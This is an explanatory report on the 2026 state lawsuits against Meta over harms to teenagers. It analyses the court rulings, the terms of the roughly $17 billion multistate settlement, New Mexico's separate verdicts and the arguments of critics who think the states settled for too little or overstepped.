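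The judge rejected two of Meta's legal arguments outright. Meta said COPPA did not cover data it had collected before learning that a user was a child, even if it later used that data to train AI models. She replied that a company often has to collect data before it can learn someone's age, so the consent rules must still apply once it finds out. The parties still disputed whether Meta had trained models on such data. Meta also asked for a four-year time limit, but she held that no time limit applied, so the states could rely on conduct going back to 2012.

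Before trial, the states won one element of their claim, that Meta had neither given parents the notice COPPA requires nor sought their consent. In its formal answers, Meta said that it could not do so for children "whom Meta does not know exist". The California Attorney General's office celebrated the order in *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026), but this part of the order was a limited victory because Meta had broken the law only if COPPA applied.

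### What the appeal courts decided

Meta appealed the 2024 Section 230 ruling without waiting for a trial. Normally a party can appeal only after final judgment, but a narrow exception covers rulings that a later appeal could not put right, such as the denial of a right not to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right, because the statute provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law.

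The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) rejected that reading on 10 August, eight days before the trial began. The judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a company can raise on appeal after losing. They reasoned that when Congress wants to protect someone from being sued at all, it says so plainly. The court dismissed Meta's appeal, along with cross-appeals by the states and other plaintiffs over the features that Gonzalez Rogers had excluded, so it did not decide whether she had excluded the right ones. Because Meta could appeal on Section 230 only after trial, the defence gave it little protection from the cost and publicity of the trial.

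Massachusetts sued Meta in its own courts, and its Supreme Judicial Court ruled on the Section 230 defence on 10 April 2026. The court held that state procedure allowed an early appeal and that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims, because the alleged harm came from Instagram's design and not from what users published (Mealey's, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). Legal Newsline reported that the decision was unanimous and covered claims of deception and public nuisance as well as harmful design.

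This approach is much more favourable to states than Gonzalez Rogers's, which treated most design features as publishing. The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits, and perhaps eliminates, Section 230 in Massachusetts. His concern is reasonable, since almost any complaint about how a site presents posts can be described as a complaint about design. But Gonzalez Rogers's approach has the opposite weakness, because a company can describe almost any feature of a social network as a way of publishing posts.

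The US Supreme Court may have a chance to choose between such readings. In August, Meta asked the Court to review an April decision by the Nevada Supreme Court in litigation over Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and submitted an *Appendix to Petition* (2026) with the request.

The settlement ended the federal case before the Ninth Circuit could rule on these issues. That court has still not decided whether Section 230 protects infinite scroll or Meta's recommendations to teenagers, or whether a state can require warnings about features that the law otherwise protects. It also did not review Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on when a denial of addictiveness is a statement of fact, whether other people's posts can make a service "directed to children", and how sure a company must be of a user's age before COPPA applies. Private lawsuits may still lead to rulings on design and warnings. In March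 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a child's mental distress in a case over allegedly addictive features, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026), and thousands of similar cases remain. The COPPA questions will probably have to wait for another government lawsuit, because parents and children cannot sue under the act.

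## What the August 2026 settlement makes Meta pay and change

Meta and the states signed their agreement on 25 August 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it the next day after pressing the lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The terms are in the settlement agreement and its exhibits, which the consent judgment incorporates. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, compared these documents with what the two sides had announced and found several discrepancies, including a difference of about $800 million in the total. The agreement took effect on 27 August, and its deadlines run from that date.

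### The payments

The payment schedule lists two sums for each of the 51 jurisdictions. Meta owes the first unconditionally and the second only if its rivals accept similar terms. Each sum is the amount of one instalment, and there are ten instalments of each. There are also two one-off payments.

| Payment | Per instalment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $1.166 billion | $11.66 billion |
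| Older privacy claims, paid once | | $0.459 billion |
| Cost fund, paid once | | $0.075 billion |
| Minimum Meta owes | | $12.19 billion |
| Ten contingent instalments | $0.502 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Maximum Meta could owe | | $17.21 billion |

The $459 million for older claims goes to 48 states and settles complaints, unrelated to teenagers, that Facebook shared users' private information with third parties. That practice was central to the 2018 scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The cost fund repays the states for investigating and litigating.

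New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the coalition, announced a minimum of $12.1 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion. Those figures match the schedule without the cost fund, since the other payments total $12.12 billion and $17.14 billion. The $18 billion figure is harder to explain. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) divides it into about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion contingent, both larger than the schedule supports. Meta also counts 52 attorneys general, while the agreement lists 51. The extra one is Texas, which has a separate deal. Money for Texas may account for the difference, but nothing in the agreement confirms this. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, uses Meta's figure.

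Some official announcements presented the contingent money as certain. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) stated that Meta "will pay over $17 billion" and that Colorado will receive close to $615 million. The $615 million is the most Colorado can receive, including contingent payments. California, with the largest share, is guaranteed about $1.54 billion and could receive $2.20 billion. New York is guaranteed $789 million and could receive $1.13 billion.

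The first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026, and the others are due every 15 January from 2027, with the tenth due in 2035. A state cannot collect until a court has entered its own consent judgment. The agreement suggests but does not require uses for the money, including crisis lines, after-school programmes, digital literacy counsellors, phone-free school zones and grants to school districts. California set aside $50 million from each of its first two annual payments for grants and consumer relief that its attorney general can direct. For tax purposes, the states will report at least half of the money as restitution and remediation. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

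### What would release the other $5 billion

The contingent payments depend on three companies: Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Each counts for as long as American teenagers can use its service.

The condition is met only if all three companies come under limits on teenagers' time that are "substantively equivalent" to a stricter version of Meta's own, with one hour a day on each app and a block from 10pm to 7am. A company can do this by signing a binding commitment with the state in question, by becoming subject to a federal or state law that imposes the limits, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify that it complies. Each company must also check the ages of users between 13 and 17 at least as strictly as Meta does, and submit to independent audits of its time limits and age checks for at least five years.

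Under the next condition, any of the three rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the state at least as much as Meta's contingent payments to that state. New York's contingent payments total about $340 million. If TikTok and YouTube are both above the profit threshold, as Meta's announcement assumes, each would have to owe New York at least that much before the state could collect its contingent payments from Meta. States can also meet this condition as a group. If all 51 jurisdictions did so together, TikTok and YouTube would each owe about $5 billion under the same assumption. Snap, a much smaller company, would have to accept the limits but probably wouldn't have to owe a matching amount.

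A law could satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second. If Congress imposed the same time limits, age checks and audits on every platform, Meta's limits would tighten, but the states would not receive the contingent money unless the richer rivals also owed the states matching sums. If a state has not met both conditions when the agreement expires in August 2036, Meta keeps that state's contingent payments.

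Meta describes the arrangement differently, naming only YouTube and TikTok and tying half of the contingent money to a payment by each. This suggests that one rival's payment could release half of the total, but the agreement contains no such division and includes Snap. Meta also published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. The argument is fair, and it also serves Meta's commercial interest. For the states, $5 billion now depends on what happens to Meta's competitors, and some critics object to that.

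A future rival qualifies for the list if, for four months in a row, at least 5 million American teenagers use it each month and spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it. It must also let them share and view images and video made by users, let them interact through comments, likes or subscriptions, and compete mainly for the time they spend on entertainment, social contact or finding new content. The parties agreed that no other platform met this definition when the settlement took effect.

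Products whose main function is an AI chatbot can never qualify, however many teenagers use them. The definition also excludes products built mainly for direct messaging, video editing, virtual reality or video games. Chatbot companies therefore cannot hold up the second phase by refusing to accept limits, and the states gain nothing under this agreement by imposing limits on them. The exclusion does not protect these companies from lawsuits. If teenagers respond to a two-hour cap on Instagram by switching to chatbots, the terms of the deal do not adjust.

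### If someone else gets a better deal

For the first two years, a clause protects the settling states from having settled for too little. If Meta reaches a pre-trial settlement with another state that pays more per resident, it must pay the settling states the difference multiplied by their combined population. If that population were 280 million, each extra dollar per resident would cost Meta $280 million. The total is capped at the value of the contingent instalments, or about $18 per resident in this example. The clause applies once at least 40 states or territories have joined. It probably weakens the bargaining position of the states that held out, because a generous settlement with any of them would be expensive for Meta. Those states can still go to trial, and the clause does not cover money that a court awards.

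A similar clause covers Meta's conduct. If, within the same two years, Meta gives another state a lower daily limit, a longer night block or tighter restrictions during school hours, the settling states receive the same terms within 30 days of the change taking effect in that state.

The settlement also protects Meta with a most-favoured-nation clause. If a state later settles with Snap, TikTok or YouTube and accepts weaker rules on time limits, age checks or auditing than Meta's, it must loosen Meta's rules to match. Without the clause, a state could collect Meta's contingent money by signing a lenient deal with TikTok. But the clause also means that such a deal would weaken the protections on Instagram.

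### Limits on teenagers' time

The central change is a default limit for teenagers of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, which resets at midnight. Once they reach it, they lose access to the features it covers. The limit does not cover messaging, settings, or video and audio that lasts at least 22 minutes. Meta cannot reach 22 minutes by stringing short clips together or padding them with silence. But a teenager who has spent two hours on Reels, Instagram's short videos, can still watch a 25-minute video, which PPC Land says gives Meta an incentive to move young users to longer formats. When the limit takes effect, Meta must not suggest long videos, messaging or its other apps.

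Teenagers cannot turn off the two-hour limit themselves, which makes it stricter than Instagram's earlier optional prompt to take a break. The Colorado Attorney General calls it a "hard cap", but a supervising parent can relax it for a day, a week, 30 days or indefinitely. How many teenagers stay within two hours will therefore depend partly on how many parents relax the limit.

Teenagers could also get around the limit by opening a second account, one of the few design problems that Gonzalez Rogers had let the states pursue as unfair. Linked accounts now share one allowance. Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to look for unlinked accounts belonging to the same teenager, and give the auditor yearly data on how well this works.

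Teenagers can use only messaging and settings between midnight and 6am. Meta must stop push notifications from 10pm to 7am, except for urgent alerts about security and the integrity of the platform. On weekdays from mid-August to mid-June, it must also mute most notifications between 8am and 3pm, though messages still come through. Teenagers can still use the apps during those school hours unless a parent chooses to block everything but messaging.

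Teenagers will also see a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and a more prominent interruption when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Meta must give the auditor data on how these pauses perform among its heavier users. It keeps wide discretion over redesigning them, because it is presumed compliant as long as it assesses the pauses, considers changes, and records what it changed or why it changed nothing.

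The daily limit and the night block, the best-known parts of the settlement, last five years, while most of the other obligations last ten. If Meta's rivals do not accept equivalent rules, both will lapse by early 2032. If they do, a second phase will run for the rest of the ten years. The night block will then cover 10pm to 7am, and each app will have its own daily limit of 60 minutes, with a combined cap of 120 minutes, the same total as before. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half the daily allowance, while one who divides two hours equally between Facebook and Instagram would lose none of it.

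### Feeds, likes and filters

Teenagers will be able to choose a home feed that shows posts only from accounts they follow, newest first. Meta must offer this feed within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not steer them towards either choice. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay, and parents will be able to impose both settings. The personalised feed and autoplay will stay on by default, however, and the states' own evidence about optional tools gives little reason to expect many teenagers to change them.

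Meta must hide like counts by default, both on teenagers' own posts and on everyone else's, and only a supervising parent can restore them. Meta tested this change in Project Daisy but decided not to make it the default. Teenagers also lose access to filters that reshape the face in ways only cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up could achieve. They can still use filters that turn someone into an animal or imitate ordinary make-up, and the states had two months to send Meta examples showing the difference. Meta says it already blocked teenagers from using cosmetic surgery filters, so only the ban on extreme make-up filters would be new.

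Several of these terms, including those on like counts, autoplay and personalised feeds, cover features that Gonzalez Rogers had removed from the unfairness claim, so the states could have won at trial without getting an order on any of them. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, described the relief as "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order", which is a reasonable assessment for these features and for the time limits. Three weeks earlier, a New Mexico court had capped use by Meta's users under 18 at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

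*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, who lists infinite scroll among the design features that the settlement leaves unchanged. The pauses interrupt the feed from time to time, but the feed still has no end.

On content, Meta mostly promised to keep existing measures, such as default settings modelled on a 13+ film rating. It must also limit repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers, such as those about dieting, muscular bodies or personal experiences of distress. It must have processes designed to give teenagers a decision within six hours on at least 90% of their reports of potentially harmful posts in English or Spanish. Meta will notify parents who use the supervision tools when their child first exchanges messages with an adult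 or repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

Much less of the agreement came from the states' deception claim. The judgment forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. The ban covers only statements made after the agreement took effect. The states can enforce it only if a majority of a six-office committee agrees, and only after giving Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction. Each state could already sue over deceptive advertising under its own law, so the main gain is that a breach would also violate a court order.

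### Sorting users by age

The protections for teenagers work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. By late August 2027, Meta must apply a method of age assurance to every user covered by the agreement in the settling states. It can use a commercial product or its own. This is the most technical part of the settlement, and technical experts took part in the talks, according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment*.

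The agreement sets targets for one kind of error, which is classifying a real teenager as an adult.

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 3% | 10% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own method | 7% | 14% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own method | 5% | 10% | August 2028 |

Under a 10% target, Meta could treat up to 100 of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 as adults, with no time limit or night block, and still comply. The measure does not count adults wrongly treated as teenagers. Meta can therefore improve its score by classifying doubtful cases as teenagers, and some adults will have to prove their age to remove restrictions meant for teenagers.

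An accredited outside tester must check each method every year, including how well it works across ages, races and genders and for people with disabilities. Meta is presumed to comply if it uses a certified commercial product as the maker intended and does not interfere with it. Meta loses that presumption if it relies on its own technology, which gives it a reason to buy from another company.

Other rules target teenagers who pose as adults. A user whose age Meta has not assessed within 14 days of joining counts as a teenager under the agreement, whatever date of birth they gave. Users who choose a method such as a face scan may complete it at most three times in a day, four times in a month and six times in two years. Without these limits, a 16-year-old could keep trying until the software made a mistake. Meta must delete data collected only to check age when it no longer needs the data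 for that purpose.

The agreement addresses some of the states' most damaging evidence about children under 13, which concerned linked accounts that Meta left running. By late February 2027, Meta must look for other accounts that probably belong to a child it has identified and start the removal process for those accounts. It must also search the child's network of friends for more under-age users. When it reviews a suspected account and finds no reliable sign of the user's age, it must presume the user is under 13 unless there is good evidence that the report was malicious.

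Meta must also build a software model to find users under 13, test a prototype within a year, and run a version against all accounts within two. At the end of the first year, Meta sets its own target for how many children the model should find, and the auditor tells the states whether that target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it must explain why in writing and describe how it will change the model. Meta may use children's data to train the model, but not for advertising or to improve its recommendation algorithms.

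### The auditor and the states' committee

An independent auditor, paid by Meta, will check whether the company has carried out these changes. Meta chooses the auditor jointly with a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents and talk to staff. Meta can withhold material covered by attorney-client privilege, but it must describe what it withheld and why. This exception may matter in practice. Law360 reported that Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns at the approval hearing about how Meta was handling privilege issues.

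Each audit covers four quarters. The auditor sends Meta a draft within 30 days of the period's end, Meta has 30 days to comment, and the final report follows 30 days later. If the report identifies a material weakness, Meta has 30 days to write a corrective plan and 90 days to get the auditor's approval and begin work. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. If Meta and the auditor disagree over access to information, the question goes to Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer, then to the states' committee, and then to a formal dispute procedure. The same procedure applies if Meta and the states cannot agree on an auditor.

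The auditor's job ends 120 days after the fifth final report. If the annual audits run without a gap, that will be in about 2032, around four years before most of the obligations expire. The age checks, hidden like counts and ban on cosmetic filters will still bind Meta after that, as could a second phase of time limits, but this auditor will no longer check them.

The public will see only part of what the auditor finds. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social platforms, who welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements but noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor must publish an executive summary of each report, without confidential data, that includes any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. Meta has also announced an independent foundation that would give researchers data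 from users who consent, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the agreement, so the states cannot compel Meta to set it up.

### No admission, and who can still sue

Meta did not accept legal responsibility in the settlement, although Weiser welcomed what he called its decision "to accept responsibility". The agreement states that nothing in it is an admission or sets a standard of care, and other plaintiffs generally cannot use it as evidence against the company. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argued that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta had conceded that law enforcers can regulate platform design. The concession is practical, because Meta has shown that it can make such changes but can still argue in other cases that no court may order them.

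In return for the money and the new rules, the settling states gave up their claims over the conduct in the lawsuit, including claims they did not yet know they had. They kept the right to bring criminal cases and most antitrust cases. The release also does not cover investigations listed in a letter that Colorado's attorney general sent on the day of signing. The agreement refers to the letter but does not attach it, so readers cannot tell which of Meta's products or practices the states are still examining.

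Individuals, school districts, local governments and tribes gave up nothing in the settlement, and their lawsuits continue, as EPIC noted. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from lawsuits over addictive features and would fail. The settlement's rules protect teenagers only in the jurisdictions that signed, which do not include Florida, New Mexico or Texas.

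### What had fallen due by December 2026

By early December 2026, the deadlines for the first payments and for choosing the auditor had passed. The deadlines for almost all of the new product changes were still to come.

| Deadline | Obligation |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2026 | First guaranteed instalment, cost fund and payment for older privacy claims |
| 26 October 2026 | Meta and the states choose an auditor |
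| Late October 2026 | States send examples of banned filters; the auditor's term begins |
| Late December 2026 | Pauses at 15, 60 and 90 minutes; choice of a non-personalised feed |
| 15 January 2027 | Second guaranteed instalment |
| Late February 2027 | General deadline for the product changes, including new ways of finding under-13s |
| Late August 2027 | Age checks for all covered users; first error targets; prototype model for finding under-13s |

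Meta's September payments totalled about $1.7 billion, less the instalments for any states whose courts had not yet entered their judgments. Meta pays those states within 30 days of entry. In September, Meta did not yet have to apply the two-hour limit or the night block. When the agreement took effect, PPC Land said the auditor's first public summary was more than a year away, so independent evidence of whether Meta has complied is unlikely before late 2027.

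## The view that the states settled for too little

Florida helped lead the original investigation of Meta, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to sign the settlement. He called the sum "weak" and said Florida would not accept "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. He also accused the other states of settling for "peanuts", according to Keller (2026), *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

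"Pennies on the dollar" is about right when the settlement is compared with what the states asked for. California's lawyer gave the court a figure of $193 billion on the eve of the trial, and Meta's guaranteed payments of $12.1 billion are about six cents on the dollar. Gizmodo reported on a Meta court filing that put the penalties sought by the four trial states at up to $1.4 trillion. But a plaintiff's demand is a poor guide to what a court will award. Better evidence comes from New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement and took Meta to judgment twice in 2026.

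### Objections to the money and the terms

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected to both the settlement's total and its payment schedule. In *Meta's $17+ Billion Settlement Cannot Buy Back Public Trust*, the group's technology policy director, J.B. Branch, argued that billions spread over a decade would not force a company as rich as Meta to rethink how it does business. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so each guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion equals roughly a week's profit. Branch also thought that Meta, given its record on privacy and children, did not deserve "a presumption of good faith".

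Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, noted that the settlement is worth about 1% of Meta's market value and called it inadequate compared with the tobacco settlement. Gioino (2026) collected her comments and those of several other critics in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*.

Arturo Béjar, the first witness in Oakland, called the settlement a significant milestone but said it "allows Meta to define harm". In *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), he said a two-hour daily limit for teenagers was like limiting them to two hours of cigarettes, because what they take in is just as bad for them. His objection to Meta defining harm fits the survey results he sent Zuckerberg in 2021, in which users reported far more harm than Meta counted under its own rules. The settlement's target for handling teenagers'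 reports measures how fast Meta replies, so Meta could meet it even if bad experiences stayed just as common.

Béjar had a higher opinion of the age checks because they come with measurements, independent tests and numerical goals. He wants the same approach to harm, with Meta judged "on effectiveness, not effort".

Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, was disappointed that the settlement leaves recommendation algorithms on by default. He said the algorithms connect children to predators and lead them into dangerous "rabbit holes". Fairplay also thought the deal relied too much on tools for parents.

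New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had already won a court order against Meta. He told Gioino that he had hoped the settlement would provide "the full strength of the protections New Mexico secured in court", including a ban on sexualised chatbot conversations with minors and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the settlement "real progress".

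### New Mexico's child-safety verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the risks its platforms posed to children, including sexual exploitation. The court split the case so that a jury would first decide whether Meta had broken the state's UDAP statute, the Unfair Practices Act, and a judge would then decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance.

The jury trial in Santa Fe ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. The jurors found that Meta had wilfully misled users about safety and had engaged in an unconscionable trade practice (Feiner, 2026). The court instructed them to count the violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they did not know the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

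The state proposed counting every teenager who used the platforms each month, a total of 207,800 according to the Santa Fe radio station KSFR (2026). At $5,000 per teenager on each of two counts, the penalty would have been about $2.1 billion. The jury found 37,500 violations per count, or 75,000 in all, and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each, which came to $375 million. Juror Linda Payton said the jurors had compromised on the number of teenagers while choosing the highest penalty, according to the German broadcaster DW. The state won on both counts but received about 18% of what it had asked for. Meta said it would appeal the verdict, PYMNTS reported.

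### The public-nuisance fund and orders

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May and ruled on 6 August. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can make a factory stop its emissions but cannot close it or take over its production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. He found that the harm affected the public at large because it spread to schools, hospitals and police work.

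Meta argued that other platforms, and conditions such as poverty, also harm teenagers' mental health. Biedscheid agreed but held Meta liable because its own contribution was substantial.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, in addition to the jury's penalties. He started from the state's estimate of what services would cost, rather than a count of violations, and then reduced it. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years, reasoning that a longer one would pay for harms that did not yet exist. He reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame, and he refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics. Treatment accounts for $420 million of the fund and screening for $90 million. The rest covers prevention, referrals and administration.

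His orders on conduct apply only to accounts in New Mexico and last five years. Meta must:

- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, and stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations about a minor;
- block messages to minors from adults they are not connected to, and never recommend a minor's account to such adults;
- have a person review each report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours;
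- limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined;
- hide like counts by default and stop most push notifications at night and during school hours.

These orders support Torrez's view that New Mexico won stronger protection against sexual exploitation. The national settlement is stricter, however, on time limits and outside checks. Two hours a day is about 60 hours a month. The settlement also bans the use of most features between midnight and 6am, and New Mexico's order has no equivalent. The settlement provides for an independent auditor, while Biedscheid refused the state's request for a monitor because the proposed standards were too vague.

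New Mexico did not get the changes to recommendations that Golin and Béjar want either. Biedscheid found that recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay help make the apps hard for teenagers to resist, but he did not order changes to any of them. He had rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to the nuisance claim, yet he thought that orders about how Meta presents posts would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also worried that restricting Meta alone would harm it unfairly while its rivals kept the same features. A state may therefore be unable to get these changes even if it wins at trial.

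Biedscheid wrote that he was largely adopting Meta's own proposals on compulsive use. The hours without notifications and the hidden like counts closely match terms that Meta accepted in the national settlement less than three weeks later. This partly supports the critics, because it suggests the settling states won some changes Meta was already willing to make. But New Mexico went through two trials and got much the same terms on those points.

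### New Mexico's $25 billion privacy judgment

New Mexico's other case began in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The state accused Meta of lying about who could see Facebook users' data and about how it handled misinformation and hate speech. On 25 September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) dates the statements to 2010–2021.

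This jury counted violations differently from the one in the child-safety case. It multiplied the number of statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them and arrived at 43,899,720 violations. That is about 1.7 million people per statement, although New Mexico had only 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million residents in 2020. The jury also found five violations of the ban on unconscionable practices.

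At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta said the court should award no more than $3.45 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set it at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes the judge's reasons. Facebook had continued to make privacy promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. After the scandal, it promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

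The method of counting violations may not survive an appeal. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the judgment is most vulnerable because the state did not have to prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the Massachusetts ruling on Section 230, saw "a lot of duplicative counting". If an appeal court allowed only one violation for each of the 1.4 million Facebook users, New Mexico could collect at most $7 billion. But Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law did not think the size of the penalty alone would lead a court to overturn it, because state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

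Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the company was confident it would win on appeal. Torrez thought an appeal could take three or four years. Meanwhile, the debt grows by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. Mathew still has to decide whether to order changes in Meta's conduct, including the independent monitor the state wants.

### Texas settles alone and Florida fights on

Texas announced its own settlement with Meta on the same day as the national one. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* values it at more than $1 billion and adds it to the national settlement's $17.1 billion to reach the widely reported total of about $18 billion. Texas has about 31 million people, so it accepted roughly $32 per resident, which is less than the other states' guaranteed share.

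Florida is still litigating. On 7 October it asked a state court to order Meta to verify users' ages and curb addictive features, arguing that the national settlement shows Meta can do both, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. Uthmeier considers that settlement too weak but is using it as evidence for a stronger order. On 5 November, WORLD's *Florida receives court win in battle against Meta* (2026) reported a court victory for the state.

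Florida also has a stricter law, which bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. On 14 October a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against the law (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). The industry's constitutional challenge continues in the trial court.

If Uthmeier wants more money per resident than the other states received, he will probably have to win it in court, because the national settlement makes it very expensive for Meta to offer him more before trial.

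### The awards per resident

The table uses populations of about 285 million for the settling states and territories, 31 million for Texas and 2.1 million for New Mexico. It leaves out the $75 million that Meta pays towards the settling states' costs.

| Outcome | Total | Per resident | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| National settlement, guaranteed | $12.1 billion | $43 | Mostly in instalments until 2035 |
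| National settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | $60 | The extra money depends on Meta's rivals |
| Texas settlement | Over $1 billion | $32 | Agreed |
| New Mexico, child-safety penalties | $375 million | $179 | Meta has said it will appeal |
| New Mexico, nuisance fund | $567 million | $270 | An appeal could delay it |
| New Mexico, privacy penalty | $25 billion | $11,900 | Appeal expected |

New Mexico's two child-safety awards total $942 million, more than the $789 million guaranteed to New York, which has over nine times as many people. But the nuisance fund had no counterpart in the Oakland trial, which concerned consumer and privacy law, so the jury's penalties of $179 per resident are the fairer comparison. That is about four times what the settlement guarantees per resident. On money alone, a settling state would have needed roughly a one-in-four chance of winning and keeping a penalty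 of that size to do as well at trial.

The critics' case is stronger on the older privacy claims. In August, 48 states and territories settled them for $459 million, or less than $2 per resident. Eight weeks later, Mathew awarded New Mexico $25 billion in a case arising from the same scandal. If an appeal court cut that award by 99%, New Mexico would still receive about $119 per resident. It would do worse than the settling states only if it lost almost the entire award, for example if the court overturned the verdict.

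### Why a state might still settle

A state with a judgment under appeal usually cannot spend the money. The losing company can post a supersedeas bond, which guarantees payment if it loses the appeal, and the state then has to wait. Appeal judges may reduce the award, order a new trial or reverse the verdict. The state may also accept less to end the dispute. New Mexico's 15% interest gives Meta a reason not to delay, but the state would receive no interest if a court threw out the award.

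An appeal can also delay changes to the apps. Under Biedscheid's order, the five-year period for Meta's new duties pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. New Mexico's teenagers could therefore wait years for the protections that Torrez considers stronger than the national ones, while most of the national changes are due by February 2027.

Washington State's experience shows how long Meta is prepared to fight, even over a far smaller sum than the settling states were seeking. In 2022 a state judge found that the company had intentionally broken a law on political advertising 822 times and imposed the maximum of $30,000 for each violation, a total of $24.7 million, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Four years later, Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reported that another order in the dispute, requiring full compliance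 with the law, was on hold while Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

Those states also faced a real risk of losing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already removed most of the design features from their unfairness claim, and the Ninth Circuit might have removed more. Even a complete victory in Oakland would have resolved the consumer claims of only four states. Phil Weiser of Colorado defended the deal by arguing that no court was likely to order as much as the deal did. New Mexico's experience supports his argument on time limits and auditing but contradicts it on chatbots and private messages.

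By acting together, the states also secured the same rules for most of the country's teenagers. Meta could more easily abandon a single small state. Gioino reports that in April it threatened to pull its apps from New Mexico rather than make the changes Torrez was seeking. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, told Gioino that the terms were "steps in the right direction" and warned against rejecting good terms because they are imperfect.

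These are good reasons for the states to have accepted less on child safety than New Mexico won, especially since the settlement brought stricter time limits and an auditor. They are much weaker reasons for settling the privacy claims for a small one-off payment.

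## The view that the settlement oversteps what government may do

Other critics think the states obtained too much. Jeff Kosseff, a legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech, objects on constitutional grounds. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) called the settlement jawboning, in which officials press a company that carries other people's speech to restrict speech that the officials could not lawfully restrict themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects most to the age checks. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, objects to officials and companies agreeing on rules in private, and to the money that depends on Meta's rivals.

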